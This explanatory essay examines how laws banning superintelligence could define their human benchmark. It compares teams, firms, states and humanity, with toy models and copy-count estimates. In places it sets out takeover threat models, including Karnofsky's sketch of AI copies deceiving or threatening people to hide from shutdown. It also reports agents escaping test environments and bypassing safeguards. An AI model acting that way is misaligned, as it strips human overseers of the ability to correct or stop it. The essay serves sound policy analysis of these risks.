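# Expert teams, firms and states as the human benchmark for superintelligence

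## What it means to compare an AI with an organisation

An organisational benchmark compares an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a coordinated group of people, such as an expert team, a company, a research field, a state or the whole of humanity. Researchers and company leaders mostly use such benchmarks when they discuss artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all cognitive tasks. Several proposals, including bills in Britain and the United States, would prohibit ASI. To obey or enforce such a law, developers and inspectors would have to know which humans its definition of ASI refers to, how many of them, and how much time they get.

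An AI's human baseline is the human performance that evaluators compare it with. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually seen as a step towards superintelligence, the baseline is roughly one person, meaning that an AGI is about as capable as one human across most cognitive tasks. Even this baseline is not fully settled. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", where "humans" could mean the average worker or the best one.

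Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects to the idea of a human level because people differ enormously in how well they do any kind of cognitive work, and an AI can be far ahead of them on one dimension while it lags on another. Aguirre therefore defines full AGI as a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top expert level, and points out that no human has this kind of intelligence. Only a large collection of top experts would have it, if one could combine them. Aguirre's benchmark for AGI is therefore already an organisation, and superintelligence lies beyond it, whereas *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses large organisations as a benchmark only for superintelligence.

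### Why a ban needs a comparator

A legislature could regulate AI without a human benchmark by capping the computing power used to train and run it, as Aguirre proposes. But computing power is a proxy for the capability that worries people, and such proxies go out of date. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, gives the example of American export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s. The threshold began at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to update it six times within a decade because chips kept getting faster, and the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from America's adversaries.

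Choosing a sensible limit for a computing cap also requires some idea of the capability the cap should prevent. This implicitly reintroduces the comparison with humans.

Stating the benchmark in law can also cause problems, because a statutory definition fixes what the law covers and what the enforcing agency may do. The same review notes that courts in many jurisdictions read a legal term by its widely shared ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists intend. A judge could reasonably take "smarter than humans" to mean smarter than a typical person, and large parts of today's software might then fall under the ban.

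### Bostrom's definition and the three forms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science, wisdom and social ability. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* loosened the comparison from the best human brains to humans in general. There, a superintelligence is any intellect that far surpasses "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018).

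The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter", so it can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all.

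Companies, governments and research fields look most like the collective form of superintelligence, and they lack the advantages of the speed and quality forms. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, points out that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone because the job splits into thousands of human-sized pieces. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists working together probably wouldn't have found general relativity, as Einstein did. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, adds that organisations are slower than their own members. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but any thinking the company contributes went into its procedures months or years earlier.

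In 1998 Bostrom argued that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and because they do many things much worse than a single brain. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. His 2014 book instead ties the collective form to a date. A collective superintelligence must vastly outperform the collectives of the early twenty-first century, and Bostrom remarks that present-day humanity might come close to superintelligence if measured against the Pleistocene. This dependence on the period chosen for comparison is awkward in a statute, because human organisations improve, partly by adopting AI, and a baseline without a date rises with them.

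An AI could beat an organisation by being faster, by having more workers, or by having ideas that none of the organisation's members would have. A rule that measures only the volume of work will miss the third. Bostrom thought that each of these forms of superiority could in time lead to the others, so a ban on only one would leave an indirect route to all three.

### Three readings of "all humans"

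The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It has more than 71,000 signatures. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly backs it. It doesn't define superintelligence, but its context paragraph comes closest, saying that AI companies aim to build systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

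The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar. It defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, and it omits the word "significantly". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes ASI as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", which covers every task but doesn't specify which humans. These differences are easy to see and fairly easy to fix. The phrase "all humans" is harder because it has three natural readings. Let $A(t)$ be the AI's score on task $t$, $h(t)$ the score of a person $h$, and $G(t)$ the score that everyone reaches by working together.

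- Each person singly: for every person $h$, $A(t) > h(t)$ on essentially all tasks.
- The best person in each field: on essentially all tasks, $A(t) > \max_h h(t)$.
- Everyone working together: on essentially all tasks, $A(t) > G(t)$.

The first two differ only in the order of "every person" and "essentially all tasks", which is easy to miss in English.

A made-up world with ten people and ten fields shows how much the choice of human benchmark matters. Each person is the expert in a different field, scoring 90 there and 30 in the other nine. When all ten cooperate and check one another's work, they score 97 in every field. Suppose "essentially all" means nine fields in ten. An AI scores 80 in every field, and a year later an improved version scores 93.

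| Reading | Score the AI has to beat | AI at 80 | AI at 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person singly | 90 in one field, 30 in nine | Superintelligent | Superintelligent |
| Best person in each field | 90 in all ten | Not superintelligent | Superintelligent |
| Everyone working together | 97 in all ten | Not superintelligent | Not superintelligent |

At 80 the AI is second best in every field. It beats any given person in nine fields out of ten, so it is already illegal on the first reading. At 93 it beats every expert at that expert's own speciality, but the ten people can still outdo it by cooperating. The gap between the first and second readings comes from specialisation, and the gap between the second and third comes from teamwork. Real people specialise far more narrowly and work in far larger groups, so both gaps could be wide outside the toy world.

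*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that a single agent combining all the abilities of existing AI systems would on average outperform any person across all problem domains, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole seen as a single agent". *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) reads Bostrom as including the combined intellectual capability of all humanity in the comparison, and treats the choice between comparing AI with isolated individuals and comparing it with whole societies as a decision about what AI research should aim for.

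For the third reading, the table assumes that a group always does at least as well as its best member. Bostrom's remark about conversation shows that this can be false, since a group that has to act jointly may be worse than one person at tasks that must be done quickly. Letting the group hand a task to whichever member is best at it removes most of the problem, but the rule for the comparison has to be explicit about this.

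### Comparisons with organisations already in use

Leaders of AI companies have been making such comparisons for years. According to OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), AI systems might within ten years outperform experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of 2023's largest corporations. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the interviewer Cleo Abram that a system would feel like superintelligence if it did better AI research than OpenAI's whole research team and ran the company better than he could (transcribed in The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next*, 2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used a country as the comparison in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), writing of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By January 2026 he expected to see it within a year or two, as Axios reported in *Behind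 the Curtain* (2026).

These comparisons are forecasts and figures of speech, not proposed legal tests. They also measure different things. The comparison with a corporation is about output, the one with a research team is about judgement in choosing experiments, and the one with a country specifies a number of people and their level of talent.

One way to put an AI and an organisation on a common scale is the person-year, one person's work for one year. Altman uses a rough version of this measure in his interview. Earlier models managed competition problems that take a professional mathematician seconds or minutes, newer ones could do olympiad problems that take a great mathematician about an hour and a half, and a significant new theorem might take a top mathematician a thousand hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that theorem would take half a person-year. In Amodei's essay, developers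 could run millions of copies of a model, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Even one million copies would do 10 million to 100 million person-years of work in a calendar year, and more than four times that if they ran day and night while the humans kept office hours.

Amodei says that cells, animals and clinical trials run at their own pace, so 10 million person-years of work by biologists would not produce 10 million person-years' worth of progress in biology. Person-year totals also ignore differences in ability. Ten thousand person-years of work by average physicists differ in kind as well as amount from ten by Einstein, so a comparison based only on person-years will favour whichever side has more workers.

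### Doing the work better, or winning

The definitions so far are performance definitions, which require the AI to do tasks better than the chosen humans. A contest definition instead requires that the AI could defeat or disable named institutions, such as an army, a central bank or a government. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is an early version of this idea. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, describes it as a technological lead sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom counts governments, along with people and computers, among the intelligent systems in that competition. Aguirre also comes close to a contest definition when warning that superintelligent systems could supplant companies, nations or civilisation as a whole.

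An AI can meet a contest definition but not a performance definition, or the reverse. An AI that is superb at finding flaws in software and mediocre at everything else might meet a contest definition if it could shut down a country's electricity supply and keep it down, but it would fail any performance definition that requires superiority on most tasks. An AI that outdoes every research team at every kind of desk work, but runs on a computer with no network connection, would meet that performance definition. Whether it meets the contest definition depends on whether the definition covers what the AI could do where it is, or what it could do if someone connected it.

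Contest definitions closely match the harm that most worries people who want a ban. If the fear is that humans lose control, the main question is whether human institutions could still stop the system, and its chemistry scores matter only indirectly. But these definitions are hard to apply in practice. An inspector can score an AI on a sample of tasks but cannot stage a fight between it and a real state. The outcome also depends on the defender. If a government hardens its power grid, the same AI may drop below the threshold, so a system might be legal under one country's definition and forbidden under another's.

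Being testable does not make a performance definition precise. *Don't Fear the Reaper* objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that would let us measure it, and the same objection applies to any law that adopts his wording unchanged.

### The drafter's decisions

Anyone writing the threshold has to make several choices, and their order matters because the early ones limit the later ones.

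1. What is the ban supposed to prevent? The context paragraph of the *Statement on Superintelligence* runs from economic obsolescence through loss of liberty to human extinction. Fear of mass unemployment points towards a comparison with workers and firms, fear of a takeover towards a comparison with states.
2. Should the test be one of performance or of contest, and against what unit: a team, a firm, a research field, a state, or everyone?
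3. How large is the human side, how long does it have, and which tools may it use, including other AI systems? The AI side needs the same treatment. A million copies working together and a single copy are very different opponents.
4. What evidence would show that a system is over the line, and where no direct test is possible, what measurable thing can stand in for it?
5. Which words carry all this into the statute? "Most" or "essentially all" tasks, and "outperform" or "significantly outperform", are choices that somebody will litigate.
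6. When does the law begin to act, and who decides? A prohibition on building something cannot wait until the thing exists, so the drafter needs warning signs that come earlier, and a body with the authority to say that one of them has appeared.

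## Deciding what the threshold should guard against

Campaigners give several reasons for banning superintelligence, and each supports a different human benchmark. The main argument for an organisational benchmark is loss of control, where AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary writing for the defence think tank RUSI in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, warns of a technology that "would strip all states of their sovereignty".

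The British bill builds this fear into its definition. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", meaning the armed forces, the Government, the intelligence services and the police. The bill will probably not become law, since bills from individual MPs very rarely do, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. The American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar covers AI that could overthrow governments, but also any AI that surpasses human intelligence, according to the statement in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*. It therefore combines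 an institutional benchmark with an unspecified human one.

### The argument from overseeing institutions

The argument for the institutional benchmark has four steps.

1. The ban exists to prevent a lasting loss of human control over AI.
2. A loss of control lasts only if no institution can detect it, stop it or reverse it.
3. Institutions can do things that no individual can, so an AI could outperform every individual and institutions could still control it.
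4. The threshold should therefore compare the AI with institutions.

The argument starts by choosing a purpose for the ban, and people who want the ban for other reasons can reject that choice. An AI that does every office job more cheaply than a person could cause mass unemployment while obeying every order. The rest of the argument gives someone who mainly fears unemployment no reason to prefer institutions as the benchmark.

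The claim about lasting loss also depends on detection, because institutions have to detect a problem before they can stop it. Let $d$ be the chance that some institution detects the loss of control within, say, a year, and let $s$ be the chance that institutions then restore control within that year. The chance that the loss outlasts the year is $1 - ds$. An AI that hides well but is helpless once found ($d = 0.5$, $s = 0.99$) stays out of control beyond the year in about half of all cases. So does an AI that everybody notices at once but that governments manage to shut down only half the time ($d = 1$, $s = 0.5$). A benchmark that measured only the ability to win a fight would rate these two systems very differently.

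"No institution" also has to mean no institution anywhere. In September 2026 the British government rejected proposals for an emergency AI "kill switch". It argued that blocking access in Britain would do little if the same systems remained available or companies developed them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). So a state can be unable to stop an AI that its police could easily stop at home, because the computers are in another country. The other country's police might still be able to stop it, and control isn't lost for good. One of the kill-switch proposals, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, defined superintelligence partly by the ability to "escape human oversight". Whether an AI meets that description depends heavily on whose oversight the drafter means.

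The word "can" is also a problem. An institution may have the power to stop something and fail to use it, through incompetence or because the people who run it prefer things as they are. Two of the objections below, about gradual change and about fraud, depend on this possibility.

The premise about institutions is the safest of the three. A tax inspector can demand a company's books because courts and police stand behind the demand, and an agency can watch thousands of firms at once and pursue a case after the officer who opened it has retired. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue more broadly, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, that individual intelligence has not been the limit on human achievement since people developed language. They say the crucial difference between Newton and Archimedes is that Newton lived later and had more giants' shoulders to stand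 on. Groups don't outperform their best members at everything, and the evidence on when they do matters for choosing between a team, a firm and a state. But the argument here requires only the weaker claim that some of the work of overseeing AI is beyond any individual.

The conclusion needs the unstated assumption that this ban can allow an AI that institutions are still able to control. If so, a benchmark of individual ability would ban some systems too early. It could also ban others too late, because enough copies of an AI no cleverer than a competent professional might overwhelm institutions.

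### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for taking this second kind of error seriously in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Bostrom and others had already described how a vastly superhuman AI might do this by out-planning and out-inventing people. Karnofsky argued that AIs with roughly human abilities would be enough.

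He built the argument on a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need. Karnofsky assumed that around 2036 a developer trains one system able to do more or less any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer. Training it takes $10^{30}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and running one copy at human level takes $10^{14}$ of them per second. The developer can then turn the computing power that trained the system over to running it:

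$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for one year each. Karnofsky put the number at "several hundred million" and compared it with the workforces and armies that might have to respond. It was over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He regarded this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the same machines.

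Karnofsky also explicitly assumed, for the sake of argument, that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and did not argue in the essay that they would want to. He described how they might survive an attempt to switch them off. They would be vulnerable early on because most of the servers would be in a few known places, so they would need a safe base. They might get one by paying, deceiving or threatening people into renting property for them, or by making a company's servers look busy with the company's work. From there they could make money, research weapons and break into other computers until they could take on the rest of the world. All of this is speculative, as he says, and his main point does not depend on any one route.

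### How the estimate has held up

The number was a forecast made in 2022, and it depends heavily on its inputs. It was based on each copy needing $10^{14}$ FLOP per second, about a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. With the central estimate, the same hardware would run about 30 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces but under 1% of the world's workers. Karnofsky expected the number to be larger if the arrival date were later, because developers would have more computing power by then.

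In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated how many human workers the output of GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, corresponded to. It put that output at about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through roughly 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would equal that of about 80 million workers. But on software tasks, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. The group's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it applied only to tasks that AI could already do. An older method, which divides the available computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses, gave about 100,000.

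The analysts estimated that one company's hardware was equivalent to between 100,000 and 80 million workers, depending on how they converted computing into labour. A legal threshold based on the number of copies would be subject to the same uncertainty.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* pages estimated that 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents could run at once on the chips shipped through 2027.

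| Estimate | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Human-level copies that one developer could run for a year, around 2036 | Several hundred million |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Human-equivalent workers on OpenAI's hardware, only for tasks AI could already do | 7 million (400,000 to about 300 million) |
| AI 2027 | Superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed in one company, end of 2027 | About 1 million |
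| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Frontier-model agents running at once on chips shipped through 2027 | 33–171 million |

A million copies at 50 times human speed do as much thinking per hour as 50 million at human speed. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also gave his "country of geniuses" 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, Axios reported. He suggested that such a country might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Fortune*).

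Karnofsky's order of magnitude therefore looks reasonable, and arguably some years early. But the largest of these totals covers chips owned by many companies in several countries, whereas his argument depends on one coordinated population.

### Replies to Karnofsky

Coordination is the weakest part of the argument. Human organisations lose much of their potential to meetings, misunderstandings and rivalry, and nobody has run a workforce of 300 million. Karnofsky says little about how the AIs would coordinate, except that they could, for example, email each other. Copies of one model might cooperate more easily than strangers do, because they have the same training and perhaps the same goals. But if their shared goal is "complete the task I was given", copies with different tasks will be trying to achieve different things.

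Barak and Edelman reject the idea of a war between humans and AIs. Humans will use AI too, so they think the relevant contest is between people with AI tools and AI systems that pursue their own long-term plans. They separate short-term work, such as a bridge design or a piece of software that others can judge on its merits, from long-term strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other staffed entirely by AI. They don't expect the all-AI firm to have a large advantage, because companies, markets and wars are chaotic, and past a certain horizon even a very capable forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

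They argue that doctors would be in charge if raw cognitive ability decided who led, and cite scores from Swedish army entrance examinations as evidence. Members of parliament averaged 6.4, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7, and doctors 7.4, yet the executives earned about three times as much as the doctors.

The Swedish data cover ordinary human variation, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside it. Barak and Edelman also wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, had had very limited success outside games, but it is now a standard way to train AI agents. Their argument is also stronger against Bostrom's brilliant strategist than against Karnofsky's scenario, which depends more on the AIs' numbers and money than on their strategy.

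Their point about AI-assisted humans is harder to answer. If every government and company has its own millions of AI workers, a hostile population of 300 million AI copies would face humans who also have AI help. Karnofsky considers this "balance of power" objection and replies that it fails if the AIs, including those people rely on for defence, collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the defenders' AI tools would stay on their side, and counting copies can't settle that.

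Karnofsky expected some warning signs but doubted that people could act on them in time, since in civil wars and revolutions people start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. The analogy is imperfect because civil wars divide a population, whereas almost everyone would have a reason to resist a hostile AI.

After these replies, the part of the essay the drafter can still use is its choice of what to count. Whether an AI threatens institutions depends on how clever each copy is, how many copies there are, how fast they run and how well they work together. A test of one copy against one expert would miss the last three.

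### Harm below the threshold, enforcement above it

An AI much weaker than a state can still do grave harm. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reports that AI agents have already broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. None of those agents could have defeated the British state. An AI that helped someone release an engineered virus might kill millions without bringing down any government, and a threshold set at state level would not cover that AI.

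The usual reply is that a ban on superintelligence is only one law among several. Ordinary regulation can deal with dangerous systems that institutions can still control, and the committee lists what British law lacks to do this, including mandatory incident reporting, safety evidence before release and a power to stop them. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, the Sanders–Casar bill combines the ban and ordinary regulation in one statute, with a new agency that would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. This answers the objection only if the other rules exist. If a legislature passes only the ban, the high threshold leaves a wide range of systems uncovered, and companies may treat them all as approved.

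The opposite worry is that nobody could enforce the rule once it is broken. If an AI can neutralise the army, the police and the government, nobody is left to arrest its developers. Under the same American summary, the new agency would supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence, but it would be hard to destroy a system that can overthrow the government.

This objection has two replies. First, a definition marks what must never exist, and officials can act on earlier triggers long before that point, as the British bill does by restricting precursor skills. Second, a system that could defeat the police might not do so, because it might be on an isolated computer or might obey an order to shut down. But supporters of the ban don't trust such a system to obey, so enforcement has to depend mainly on the early triggers.

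### Authority, force and money

Institutions rely on more than thinking. A court order works because people comply with it or bailiffs enforce it. An AI could out-argue every judge in the country and still have no power to freeze a bank account. On this objection, a cognitive comparison with institutions measures the wrong thing.

This is correct up to a point, and it counts in favour of contest definitions over performance definitions. But thinking isn't therefore harmless. The list of abilities that Karnofsky takes from Bostrom includes breaking into software across the world, manipulating people, generating wealth and developing weapons, all of which convert cognitive work into resources or force. People can also give an AI authority directly, even if it isn't clever. A police force that lets software decide whom to stop has given it some of the state's power.

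It is unclear how well an AI could turn intelligence into power. Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence helps much with manipulation, and point out that people struggle to talk a dog out of a bone. Stealing money or passwords looks easier, since the AI would mostly have to beat other computers. Whoever drafts the threshold can't settle this in general, but the test should cover the power an AI could acquire as well as what it can work out.

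### Losing control without a contest

The most serious challenge to the argument comes from people who share the fear behind it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control without any AI seizing power or beating anyone. In their view, economies, cultures and states broadly serve human needs partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems need human labour and thought to function, and so have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to contribute.

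States depend on their people in three main ways. They need taxes, which gives them a reason to make citizens productive. They need soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside while a government falls. They also need officials and judges, who use some discretion in interpreting the law. AI could replace people in all three roles. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can pay less attention to citizens whose taxes they don't need.

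Each step could look like an improvement. Crime falls, services get faster and elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the law already is. States that resist this fall behind states that don't, and firms face the same pressure. Companies that profit from the change use their money to influence politics and culture, which weakens the institutions that might have restrained them. At the extreme, people can no longer influence decisions or obtain resources, perhaps not even enough to feed themselves.

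A contest definition could miss this completely. It could happen without any AI being able to defeat the armed forces, since the government might have bought AI to run them. In principle the state could still detect and reverse the change, but fewer and fewer people within it would have both the wish and the influence to do so. The process also needs only AI that competes with people in most roles, which is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, so even a performance threshold set at the level of whole organisations could come too late.

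Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this kind of scenario leaves too much out. Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People in their story slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although conflict and organised resistance have shaped how earlier societies took up technology. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as an open door that people can decide whether to walk through. People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could set off a political upheaval before any AI is capable of taking over.

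Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They answer that pressure in one area spills into others. For instance, when citizens try to protect jobs through the state, companies use their growing wealth to lobby it. Jedlička's criticism still seems fair when applied to their confidence in a smooth decline. But much past resistance worked through strikes, mutinies and withheld taxes, which are effective only while somebody needs the workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about that dependence, the timing of the resistance matters more than whether it happens.

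An institutional threshold therefore can't be the only defence against gradual loss of control. A legislature worried about this needs separate rules on delegation, such as how much of the police, army or courts a government may automate. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### The fraudster who beat the regulator

A contest definition can also be too easy to meet, because lone humans have already defeated institutions. Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors fictitious profits out of later investors' money. Over 16 years, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, received six substantive complaints and conducted five probes without exposing the scheme, according to ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says*. Madoff cheated investors of billions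 of dollars, and the scheme came to light only when he confessed in December 2008.

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found that the agency had more than enough information to investigate properly and could have uncovered the fraud at any time from June 1992. It found no evidence that personal or financial connections had influenced the staff, and blamed systematic breakdowns in how the agency examined and investigated firms. At one point investigators asked Madoff for his account number at the independent clearing house that would have held records of his trades, and he thought he would be caught. According to CNN Money's *SEC investigation* (2009), they never followed up, although a simple inquiry to one of several outside parties could have shown that he was not trading in the volumes he claimed.

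Madoff would pass a test of superintelligence that required circumventing a government agency only once, so the test should require more than one success. Suppose an agency catches a given fraud in 20% of its probes, independently each time. It will miss the fraud in all five of five probes about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), so one escape is weak evidence of unusual ability. People also remember Madoff because his fraud lasted. Many other fraudsters tried and failed, and a fair estimate of how easily the SEC can be fooled would have to count them. An AI that makes thousands of attempts at once may likewise succeed in one by luck, so its failures would have to be counted too.

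The independence assumption makes the SEC look better than it was, though. The watchdog blamed systematic failings, and later attackers can exploit the same weakness in an agency's procedures. An AI that found such a weakness could use it repeatedly and share it with every copy of itself. Repeated success against one agency might then show only that the agency was bad at its job. A drafter has to decide whether to compare the AI with institutions as they are or with institutions that do their jobs properly, and the Madoff case is a reason to test against both.

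Madoff could not resist once people knew about his fraud. He confessed in December and by the following June he was serving a 150-year sentence. In the terms used earlier, his $d$ was low for 16 years and his $s$ was close to 1. Despite his success against the SEC, he did not threaten the American state's ability to recover control.

### What the threshold must measure

A threshold built on this argument has to measure how long an AI could keep acting against the will of the institutions responsible for it. The drafter must set a period and a probability, and both are political choices about acceptable risk. For example, a clause might cover any system with more than a 1% chance of staying out of control for a year.

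The estimate has to cover the whole deployment, meaning as many copies as the developer could run, at full speed and working together. It has to specify what access the AI starts with, such as a bank account or an internet connection. Hiding and resisting need separate scores, because high ability at either may be enough, and both scores should come from repeated attempts, including the failures. The institutions opposing the AI should have their normal legal powers and their own AI tools. They should already know that something is wrong when resistance is tested, but not when hiding is tested, because the hiding test has to show whether they would have looked without being told.

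## Choosing the unit: team, firm, research field, state or humanity

A legislature that wants an organisational benchmark has to choose between an expert team of a few people, a firm, a research field, a state and the whole of humanity. A larger unit sets a higher bar only on tasks where large groups do much better than small ones. On other tasks, ten thousand people barely outperform the best person among them, so it hardly matters which unit the law names.

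### Go and aircraft design

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI safety, illustrates the difference with two examples. If a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, before computers could beat the best humans, it could have chosen the strongest player on its staff and had thousands of colleagues offer advice. The company would probably still not have played far above that player's level, and so would have lost to the world champion. But the best airliner Boeing can produce is far better than the best one any single Boeing engineer could design.

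Different people can design the parts of an airliner or a smartphone at the same time, but choosing a Go move can't be divided this way. Many people can suggest moves, but someone has to judge the whole position, and that person's skill limits the result.

Arbital describes corporate strategy as closer to Go than to aircraft design, and companies as usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often worse than their chief executive, but it offers little data for this. A reader's comment on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of evidence about groups, gives one reason to believe it. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or abandons a bad project, and in many of these cases investors had known about the mistake for years but had no way to profit from making the company fix it.

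If Arbital is right, an AI slightly better than the best human strategist would out-plan every company and probably every government, but might still be unable to design an airliner as well as Boeing.

### What extra people add

A group can beat its best member by making more attempts. Suppose a problem is so hard that each expert has a 1% chance of solving it. If 100 experts try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

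$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

With 459 experts it reaches 99%. A problem that nearly always defeats an individual can therefore be routine for a research field.

The calculation depends heavily on the experts' chances of success being independent, and experts who trained at the same universities and read the same journals tend to get stuck in the same places. If nine out of ten problems are impossible for everybody and each expert has a 10% chance of solving the tenth, each expert's average chance is still 1%. But 100 experts will solve a randomly chosen problem only about 10% of the time, because they almost certainly solve the possible one and never solve the others. Somebody also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a crossword clue but hard for a business plan.

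The best member of a larger group also tends to be more able, though the gain shrinks quickly as groups grow. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 randomly chosen people will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. On an IQ scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, those two people would score about 138 and 158. The best of eight billion would be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. So going from 10,000 people to the entire world, 800,000 times as many, raises the best member's ability about as much as going from one random person to 100.

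Real groups are not random samples. A firm that recruits well may have better mathematicians among its 100 employees than a city has among its 100,000 residents. At tasks like Go, a rich firm or a state can hire the champion, so its ability is nearly the same as all of humanity's.

All of this ignores coordination loss, the part of a group's potential that disappears because its members must communicate, agree and divide the work. A group of $n$ people contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which comes to 10 pairs for a team of five, 4,950 for 100 people and about 50 million for 10,000. Suppose every pair has to talk for 15 minutes a week and everyone works 40 hours. The hours left for other work are

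$$n \times \left(40 - 0.25\,(n-1)\right)$$

If each person works 40 hours a week and spends 15 minutes of that talking with every other member, a team of five has 195 of its 200 hours left for other work. A group of 80 has 1,620 hours left, but a group of 100 has only 1,525, so adding the last 20 people reduces the total. At 161 people, talking takes up all the hours.

Organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If each person reports to one manager, 100 people need only 99 links. But information then passes through several people, which slows it down and introduces mistakes, and those at the top make decisions based on summaries. Research fields avoid the problem by publishing, since one paper can reach thousands of scientists without thousands of conversations.

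### Kasparov against the world

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked chess player, started an internet game against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They discussed each move on a bulletin board and then voted on it. Four young players, the youngest aged 14, recommended moves to them. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

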